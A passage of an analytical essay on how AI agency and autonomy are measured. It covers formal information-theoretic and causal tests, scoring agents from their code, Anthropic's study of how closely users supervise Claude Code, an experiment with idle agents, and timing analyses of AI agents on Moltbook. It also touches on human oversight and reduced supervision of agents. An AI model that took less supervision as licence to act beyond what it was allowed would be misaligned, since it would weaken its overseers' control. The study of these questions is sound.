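The exclusive-or device remains difficult even for the causal version. It scores 1 by the first formula but 0 by the second, because its state and input jointly determine its next state, which can't be predicted from the present state alone. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues wrote in an early working paper that the first formula works well whenever the system can't influence its environment. The 2008 version adds the condition that the system and environment must not jointly determine the next state in this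 way. So they would probably not put much weight on the device's score of 1.

### A model and its transcript

The exclusive-or device still shows what happens when we move a system's boundary. Suppose a stateless model receives a stored transcript and a new input, each a single fair bit. It outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and the harness saves the output as the new transcript.

If we count only the model as the system, the transcript and the input are both part of its environment. Together they determine the next output, so the model scores 0. If we count the transcript as part of the system, the environment is just the input. The same input can then lead to either output, depending on the transcript, so the model and transcript together score 1. The machine is the same in both cases, so a sceptic who calls the model a passive component and an engineer who calls the whole program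 autonomous could both apply this formula correctly to support their view.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) also prove in *The Information Theory of Individuality* that widening the boundary can never lower the score under either formula. They wanted to identify biological individuals, such as cells or ant colonies, from measurements alone, without assuming where each one ends. Their procedure is to start with a few variables, add others, and see whether autonomy increases. A variable that doesn't increase it belongs to the environment.

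In the example, this procedure sensibly includes the transcript, because adding it to the model raises the score from 0 to 1. If a coin supplies the inputs, the procedure sensibly leaves it out, because adding it keeps the score at 1. However, the procedure would also count an unrelated metronome in the next room as part of the agent, because adding it would raise the score from 1 to 2. The formula adds up the parts' contributions whether or not the parts are related.

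Krakauer and colleagues use a second quantity, I(S′; E | S), which measures how much new information flows in from the environment and should be low for a true individual. It is 1 for the model and transcript together and falls to 0 if we include the coin, so in this example the two quantities give different boundaries for the individual.

### Networks that succeed at the same task

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compared many such measures on simulated agents whose structure was completely known. Each agent had a tiny network of sensors, up to four hidden units and three motor units. Simulated evolution determined how the units were connected and what each one computed, so agents could succeed at the same task with very different networks.

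The agents had to follow a winding path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. In the easiest version, each symbol always meant the same thing. In two harder versions, with two and four symbols, the meanings changed at random between trials, so it helped to work out and remember what each symbol meant. Albantakis ran the evolution 50 times for each version and took one agent from the end of each run. All 50 agents from the easiest version completed every path, as did 31 from the two-symbol version and 16 from the four-symbol version. Albantakis compared these 97 agents.

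The first of Bertschinger and colleagues' formulas, applied with four steps of sensor history, gave nearly 0 bits for the easy task and about 1 bit for the harder ones. That bit probably corresponds to the remembered meaning of a symbol. Agents evolved for the same task scored almost the same however they were built, so the formula mostly measured what the task required. The causal version covers every state a network could be in, not only those it reached during the task, and its scores varied widely between agents on the same task.

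Other measures differed even more. Integrated information, or Φ, measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another as a whole. It is always 0 if signals between different units travel only forward. Evolution produced successful networks of this kind for all three tasks, as well as successful networks whose hidden units fed back into one another. Albantakis also calculated how much an agent's hidden units, rather than its sensors, directly caused its movements. This varied widely and didn't correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy.

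Albantakis concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. This is true if we measure autonomy by Φ or by the causal formula, but it can't persuade someone who defines autonomy by behaviour to adopt those measures. Φ is defined so that a network without feedback between its units scores zero. The agents also behaved differently from one another, completing the same paths by various strategies, and two of the agents with four symbols did so without any sensor that could detect the symbols. A fairer test would compare agents that made exactly the same moves in every trial but had different networks.

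The comparison reveals a serious problem with how the original measure treats memory. The remembered meaning of a symbol came from the environment, so someone who knew enough of the environment's history could work it out, and the agent would lose its one bit of autonomy. Likewise, if the transcript started at a known value and we know every input since, we can calculate its current contents, and the score for the model and transcript falls from 1 to 0.

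Albantakis warns that with a long enough history the measure may capture only random noise in the system's own units. A doctor's twenty years of experience would then add nothing to their measured autonomy, whereas Russell and Norvig would call a doctor who relies on that experience more autonomous than one who only follows a manual. Albantakis thinks memory gives a system some autonomy from its immediate surroundings, and that we shouldn't discount it altogether. Bertschinger's research report for the Max Planck Society (2009) likewise describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory. How much history we include therefore matters a lot, and the formula doesn't specify it.

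### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a test that needs only a system's inputs and outputs. It turns Dennett's idea of the intentional stance into a calculation. We can describe a system as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which has a goal and usually takes the best action for achieving it. If we start by giving the two descriptions equal probability, Bayes' rule says that

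P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or many possible rules.

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, each of the triangle's moves depends on its last move and what is in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10^14 possible rules. Under the agent description, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and occasionally makes a mistake. Each number in the table is the negative logarithm of the probability that a description gives to the triangle's moves, so the description with the lower number explains the moves better.

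| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Probably a device (92%) |

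When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description made its moves about 940 times as probable as the device description did, which gives a 99.9% probability that it was an agent. When the triangle changed direction halfway, it counted as an agent only because the calculation allowed for changes of mind. Without that allowance, the agent description would have scored 92.1, and the device description would have scored better.

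The test is entirely behavioural. One part of the Go program AlphaGo chooses moves by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Even so, Orseau and colleagues say it strongly invites the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of all its numerical settings. Block's table of conversations would presumably pass for the same reason. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

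The payroll script is on the borderline too, as long as nothing goes wrong. Suppose that in an ordinary month both descriptions give a probability of 0.99 to what the script does. After ten ordinary months, the probability that it is an agent is still 50%. Then the file of hours goes missing, and the script prints an error and stops. The device description gives this a probability of 0.99 as well. On the agent description, a system that wants the staff to be paid would usually look for the file, so suppose that it gives only 0.05. The probability of an agent falls to

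0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99) ≈ 4.8%,

and after a second such month it is about 0.25%. Someone could rescue the agent description by saying that the script wants to pay people if the file is there and to print an error if it isn't. But that is just the device's rule rewritten as a goal, and under a prior that favours short descriptions, a longer goal starts with a lower probability. The timer makes little difference either way, since starting on the 28th of the month is easy to describe as a rule or as part of a plan.

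*Agents and Devices* defines agency relative to an observer, because the results depend on which explanations the observer starts with and the initial probability given to each. If long computations are not penalised, any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a program that works out what the agent would do, which lengthens the description by at most the length of that program. If computing time is penalised for devices but not for agents' planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by giving goals a lower initial probability, but someone has to choose how much lower. The method has also had little testing on realistic systems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the original experiments used only small grids, and attempts related experiments in more complex environments.

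### Would it have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to testing for agents in this way. If a system has only two possible actions, its behaviour is so simple that describing it by a goal can't make the description much shorter. A system can also do the best thing by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to stop it, since it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

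They therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

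and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse has the chance to learn this, it should start going left. It should also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.

Experiments like these can identify the mouse's decision and its goal without anyone assuming them. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, such as the ice or the placing of the cheese, and records whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes. Next, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Finally, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse then has no reason to respond to where the cheese is,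 so it must have been responding earlier because of what its choice would bring about.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, a procedure of this kind correctly identifies every decision and goal in a system. For example, the agents must always choose optimally, and the experimenter must be able to change any mechanism and let the agents find out about the change. Such changes are possible in some software simulations but rarely with people or companies.

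If the bank changed its system so that each instruction to pay an employee took money out of that employee's account, the payroll script would send the same instructions as before, so by this test it isn't an agent. The version that checks each account and resends failed payments isn't one either, because it would find that the money hadn't arrived, send the instruction again, and take out even more. Feedback is enough to correct expected errors, but this test requires a system to change what it does when its corrections have the opposite effect.

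The script together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because a programmer who knew about the bank's new system would have written a different script. *Discovering Agents* says the same about thermostats and their designers. It also says that a program trained by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once training has ended, although the training process is. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight rather than a defect, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But we sometimes learn from the test whether the company is an agent when we wanted to know whether the script is.

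This test is behavioural, since nobody has to look inside the mouse, but it also covers what the mouse would do in circumstances that may never arise. That makes it better than Orseau and colleagues' test at separating luck from purpose, but harder to carry out. Neither test shows whose goal a system is pursuing. A clerk who would find another way to pay the staff if the bank changed its system counts as an agent under both tests, even if the clerk only does what the company orders. Passing is therefore evidence of Castelfranchi's executive autonomy, but not motivational autonomy.

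### Does it depend on a frame of reference?

The result of Kenton and colleagues' procedure can also depend on which variables we include. One of their examples is a learning program with two parts. A critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. If we include the critic's ratings among the variables, the procedure finds two agents, one trying to predict accurately and the other trying to get a high rating. If we leave the ratings out, it finds a single agent trying to get reward, which is also an accurate description of the program.

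In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices like this. They divide the conditions that Barandiaran and his co-authors proposed into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. A reference frame is a set of four commitments that let us decide whether a system meets these conditions, and Abel and colleagues argue that each commitment is arbitrary.

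They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of what acts and observes or just an object in the person's hand. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on the choice of causal variables, as with the actor and critic.

The case is stronger for goals, because we can describe any system as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output could be described as having the goal of giving that output. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour face a precise version of this problem. If a system values every outcome at zero, every action is equally good for it, so any behaviour is consistent with valuing nothing. To rule out such goals, we need a further principle, such as preferring goals that are simple or that help us predict, and we can't determine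 from behaviour alone which principle to use.

Whether a system adapts depends on what we count as a change. Suppose the language-model program in charge of the payroll finds from a result that its renaming command deletes files, so it stops using the command and copies the remaining files instead. We could say that it has adapted because it now acts differently, or that it hasn't because the model is still the same fixed function from histories to outputs and has only received a different history. The program does what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent only on the first view, since on the second it is a frozen policy.

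Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They give neither a formal definition of a reference frame nor a proof that agency depends on one, though they expect both to be possible.

One reply is that some systems determine part of the frame themselves. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, distinguish the variables that an observer uses to describe a system from those that the system itself generates and responds to. The bacterium *E. coli* suppresses its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a fall in oxygen. If warmth no longer precedes a lack of oxygen, bacteria can evolve a weaker response. Temperature therefore matters to the bacterium whether or not a biologist is measuring it. The same reasoning may help with the transcript, since we could change one bit of it and see whether the program's next output changes,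 and the result wouldn't depend on where we drew the boundary. But an observer still has to decide which of the things that affect a system's behaviour are part of it, because temperature affects the bacterium without being part of it.

A result can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track while staying still relative to the seat. Once we say what we are measuring the speed against, there is only one right answer. Similarly, the model scores 0 without its transcript and 1 with it, and two people who prefer different boundaries can agree on both figures. Abel and colleagues give good reasons to think that more than one frame is often plausible, but this doesn't imply that all frames are equally good or that changing the frame always changes the answer.

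If we leave out the programmer, for instance, the payroll script fails Kenton and colleagues' test whether or not we count the timer as part of it, because in either case it would go on taking money from the staff. This conclusion seems as secure as most claims about machines. The comparison with speed is limited, though, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames and know which quantities stay the same. Nobody has yet worked out such rules for agency, so for now we have to check case by case whether a conclusion holds when the frame changes. The conclusion about the payroll script does, but whether the language-model program passes the same test still depends on whether we count reading a new history as a change of policy.

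## What do measurements of working AI agents show?

A formal test of agency can classify the same language-model program differently depending on how we describe it. For practical purposes, people who run such programs need to know how much a system will do without them. Some researchers have tried to find out by reading the code around a model, and others by recording what working agents do.

### Scoring agents without running them

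Running an unfamiliar agent to see what it does costs money and may cause damage. Cihon and colleagues therefore scored ten applications from their code alone. All ten used AutoGen, an open-source framework for building programs in which language-model agents talk to one another and use tools. Three researchers scored each application's autonomy as low, middle or high on five attributes. The numbers in brackets show how many applications got each score.

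| Attribute | Low autonomy | Middle | High autonomy | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Tools for specific actions (2) | Can run any code (8) | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power (1) | A container that protects the host machine (2) | Access to the internet and the host machine (7) | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed order of steps (2) | Flexible, but with a limit on rounds (5) | No limit (3) | 0.67 |
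| Human in the loop | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about stopping (1) | Never consults the user (7) | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) | 0.47 |

Many of the scores depend on a single setting. For orchestration, the raters looked for a limit on the number of rounds. The language-model program that got the staff paid had a limit of fifty, so it would get a middle score. Deleting the limit would raise the score to high, even though a run that needs only two rounds would not change.

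The original payroll script would score low on orchestration because its steps run in a fixed order, but high on the human-in-the-loop attribute because it never consults anyone. GPT-Academic, one of the ten applications, has the opposite combination, since it has no limit on rounds but always consults the user. Cihon and colleagues don't add up the five scores, which seems wise because a total would hide these differences.

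The measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. It was 0.64 overall. The low figure for actions has a practical explanation, which is that developers often write their own tools or add other frameworks, and these are harder to assess than a standard setting. But part of it may come from the statistic. Kappa gives raters little credit for agreeing when nearly every application gets the same score:

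actual agreement = chance agreement + kappa × (1 − chance agreement).

If the raters' individual scores were spread in the same proportions as the final scores, two raters would agree by chance 68% of the time about actions but only 38% of the time about orchestration. The formula would then give an actual agreement of about 78% for actions and 80% for orchestration, so the raters may have found the two attributes almost equally easy to score.

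A different problem with the human-in-the-loop score is that an application may contain one agent that consults the user and several that consult no one. Two of the ten, Dream Team and GraphRAG, are built this way, but Dream Team scored high and GraphRAG scored low. The difference may be whether the person is a fallback or the main source of input. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on the kind of action that needs approval.

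The study defines autonomy by behaviour but measures permission. A reader can tell from an agent's code that nobody has to approve its commands, but not whether the agent will do anything worth approving, how it will respond to a user's corrections, or how the effects of its actions will change what it does next.

### How people use one agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines behaviour instead. It covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and other companies' agents that use Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

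The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. However, the cut-off for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the fall was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people came back from holiday to more narrowly defined work.

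Turn length is a poor measure of autonomy, as the study acknowledges. Anthropic sells a version of one model that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of producing output, the faster version would finish it in 18 minutes with no less autonomy. The figures have also become dated quickly. In November 2026 the team of agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked for more than a day, although not in a single turn. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 reports that people use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week, but that figure doesn't measure how closely they supervise it.

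Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can choose to approve all actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves each command intervenes every time but has little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who dislike giving an agent that freedom may also stop using it before their 750th session. That would raise the figure even if nobody changed their habits.

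The same product can work under close control for one person and almost unsupervised for another. The longest turns also grew steadily instead of jumping with each new Anthropic model, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Anthropic concludes that autonomy arises from the model, the product's design and the way a person supervises it, and isn't a fixed property of a model or system.

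The agent also affects how much supervision it gets. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The study describes this as the agent limiting its own autonomy, but adds in a footnote that stopping to ask is itself a form of agency. The footnote seems more accurate. An agent that asks only when a request is unclear has more control over its work than one that a setting forces to ask before every step, even if both ask the same number of questions.

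### A high score for a routine check

Anthropic could see individual tool calls by other companies' agents, but not whole sessions. It had Claude score nearly a million of these calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it seems to be operating independently.

Routine checks of a system's health, which an agent performs on a timer, had one of the highest average autonomy scores, 8.0. Their average risk score was 1.1, close to the minimum. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and sending meeting reminders 7.6, while retrieving patients' records on request averaged only 3.2.

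Checking whether a computer is still working scored higher than trading, even though trading involves more choices, probably because nobody is giving instructions when a timed check runs. Somebody wrote the schedule and decided what to check, but that person may not appear in the text that Claude scored. A payroll script that starts on a timer would presumably score high on this scale too.

Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level and uses the scores only to compare actions with one another. It also warns that an agent that appears to act independently may have a person reviewing its work later, outside Anthropic's view. The scores are therefore better evidence that no person was involved at that moment than that the agent was making its own decisions.

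### Do code and conduct agree?

Cihon and colleagues suggest comparing scores from code with observations of running agents, but they leave this to future work, and Anthropic's study covers different systems. Still, its findings show how the two methods would give different results. Someone who inspected Claude Code's default settings would find that it asks for approval before acting and would give it a low score on that attribute. That score would be wrong for over 40% of the most experienced users' sessions, because the code also allows Claude Code to act without asking, and users chose that option.

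In *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of agents for chemistry research, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grade systems using evidence of both design and behaviour. A system's grade depends on the outermost feedback loop that it demonstrably completes without mandatory human intervention. Whether intervention is mandatory depends on the design, but only behaviour can demonstrate that the system completes the loop. Fixed workflows and assistants are on the lowest of four levels. An agent that proposes a molecule, calculates its properties and revises the proposal is on the second. The third level requires an agent to respond to the results of physical experiments, and the fourth requires it to pursue a scientific agenda.

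An advantage of this scale over measuring time is that a payroll script could run untouched for ten years and still be on the lowest level, because its steps are fixed. The disadvantage is that the scale partly measures capability. A highly intelligent agent without laboratory equipment can't reach the third level, even if nobody supervises it.

### Agents with nothing to do

All these agents had assigned tasks. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested agents without one. The experiment ran six models three times each. In every run, the program called the model for ten cycles and fed the model's final text from each cycle into the next. The agent could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply. It couldn't run code or do anything else outside the experiment.

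The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

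In one o3 run, the agent began with ant colonies, which find short routes by following scent trails. It invented an algorithm with a second, repellent scent for marking bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced the steps in text and found four bugs. In a Gemini run, the agent predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its own notes instead, and spent the final cycle discussing why the prediction had failed. In an Opus run, the agent began with the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship stays the same if we replace every plank, and moved on to whether it lasted from one cycle to the next itself.

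The prompt described the model as an autonomous agent "designed for continuous exploration" that existed in cycles and "must proactively choose what to explore". An agent that then explores the nature of its cycles is following instructions fairly closely, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it wanted to do once nobody was controlling it. The agent also had no way to stop, because the program called it again as soon as it finished.

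The loop also supplied some of the structure, because it fed each output back through a template for reflection and planning. This template seems sufficient to explain the resulting cycles of reflection and planning, which Szeider describes as having emerged spontaneously in every run and suggests may be a fundamental pattern.

The operator also had some influence. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent can look into anything it likes. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic. The models that turned inward generally talked with the operator more, with Sonnet sending an average of 8.3 messages per run and o3 only 0.7.

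The differences between models are harder to explain away, because all six had the same prompt and the same loop, neither of which mentions ants. Szeider had set the models to produce output with very little randomness, but this can't fully explain their consistency. GPT-5 and Grok both ran at the lowest setting, and GPT-5 repeated the same pattern while Grok showed a different one each time. The models evidently have different tendencies when a request leaves nearly everything open, and Szeider attributes these to training.

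In one sense o3 set its own goal, because nobody told it to improve an ant algorithm. But a prompt did tell it to choose something, a little like a pupil being told to choose an essay topic. A stronger test would vary the prompt, for instance by removing the word "exploration" or letting the agent end the run, to see which patterns remained.

### Autonomy by the clock

In late January 2026 a website called Moltbook opened as a social network for AI agents. Many of them ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent on a timer called a heartbeat. At each heartbeat the agent followed a list of instructions, looked at the site and might write something. Within days the site had posts about machine consciousness and a religion based on crustaceans, as well as manifestos against humanity, and newspapers around the world reported on them.

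Security researchers then discovered that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. Journalists found that people could also post directly under an agent's name. It was therefore unclear how much the agents had done by themselves.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out from the times of the posts. An agent that acts on its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, Li reasoned, whereas a person who tells an agent to post will do so at odd times. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

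CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap.

If an account posts exactly every four hours, its CoV is 0. If the gaps between posts are 30 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and 14 hours, the average is still four hours but the CoV is about 1.4. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li traced six of the site's most famous themes to their earliest posts, and none came from a clearly autonomous account.

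This may well be right about the religion and the manifestos, but the test has serious weaknesses. Li had no set of posts whose real origin was known, and relied instead on what happened when the site closed after a security breach and everyone had to reconnect their agents. In one place the paper reports that irregular accounts came back first, because their owners were paying attention. In another it explains a rise in regular accounts by saying that they resumed before human operators returned. Both can't be the main story. (Li also calls this a 44-hour shutdown, although the times given for its start and end are nearly 68 hours apart.)

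The heartbeat changed during the study. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the interval between checks was cut from four hours to half an hour on 5 February. An agent that posted at every scheduled check, with ten gaps of four hours followed by thirty of half an hour, would have an average gap of 1.375 hours, a standard deviation of about 1.52 hours and a CoV of 1.1. Li's test would class this agent as human-influenced, even though all the variation came from following its timer.

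Zerhoudi and colleagues also examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end of their 40-day study. By their measure, 99 were irregular, yet the accounts' median gap between actions was under four minutes. One account acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person to have been typing. They counted comments as well as posts, whereas Li left comments out because agents often write them in response to others, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. But Zerhoudi and colleagues' results show that automated activity can be very irregular.

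The share of agents found to be possibly under human control depends heavily on the test. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied two timing tests to one sample of Moltbook agents. One test classed 8.8% as possibly under human control, and the other 20.1%.

In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) argues that regular timing can prove automation, but irregular timing can't prove that a human was involved. An agent may act between heartbeats because somebody mentioned it, or stop posting because its owner closed a laptop. Lewis relies instead on speed. One account posted two comments of more than 700 characters less than a millisecond apart, so a person can't have written them by hand.

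Other researchers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) treats three or more consecutive posts less than a second apart as a sign of a "puppet", an account that somebody is using as part of a coordinated group. This sign alone flagged 98,504 of 174,458 agents. Li makes a similar inference about four accounts that wrote about a third of all the comments in the initial sample. When several of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li took this precision as evidence that one person was running them all, although elsewhere in the paper Li treats precise timing as a mark of autonomy.

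These inferences are compatible if we separate two questions. Speed and regularity are evidence that software sent a message without waiting for a person, but they don't show who decided what the software should do. For example, a person can decide to flood a website with comments, write a script to do it, and leave it running unattended.

### Why would a timer be a sign of autonomy?

It still seems odd to identify autonomous agents by how regularly they post. If the payroll script posted a notice on the 28th of every month, the gaps would vary only with the lengths of the months. Its CoV would be about 0.03, which would place it among the most autonomous accounts on Moltbook. An agent that read the site every half hour but used its judgement to post only when it had something to add would have uneven gaps, and Li's test might well class it as human-influenced.

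Something like this may have happened in March, when Moltbook rewrote its instructions and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by 48%, though they had only four days of data after the change. If agents were now skipping some of their turns, their timing would have become less regular. Earlier, agents had mostly ignored general advice to vote for good posts, and votes for comments rose slightly when the advice became an explicit instruction in the routine. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that behaviour on the site is largely "downstream of three markdown files", the plain-text files that hold Moltbook's instructions.

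Li's test makes more sense as a narrower test of whether a person chose when to make each post. A timer is reasonable evidence that nobody did. A system that posts on a timer is autonomous in the sense that nobody intervenes, but the test doesn't show who set the goal or who could have intervened. The formula that gives a blind clock a high autonomy score has a similar weakness, since it also gives a high score to a system that carries on regardless of its surroundings.

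People can strictly control the content of an agent's posts even when the timing is automatic. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that Moltbook's agents are not fully autonomous, because their owners write files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. Some owners specify much more than others. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on the site. A timer woke each agent every 20 minutes to follow the same seven steps in order, about 400 times in a week, and the researchers restarted stalled sessions by hand. If these agents posted each time, their timing would look highly autonomous to an outsider, who would not know about the checklist or the restarts.

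More data on timing wouldn't solve this. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that for any post an agent might write by itself, its owner could have given private instructions that produced the same text at the same time. Patterns across many accounts can still give some evidence of how common such instructions are. But to find out whether the agent or its owner decided on a particular post, an investigator would need to see the owner's instructions.
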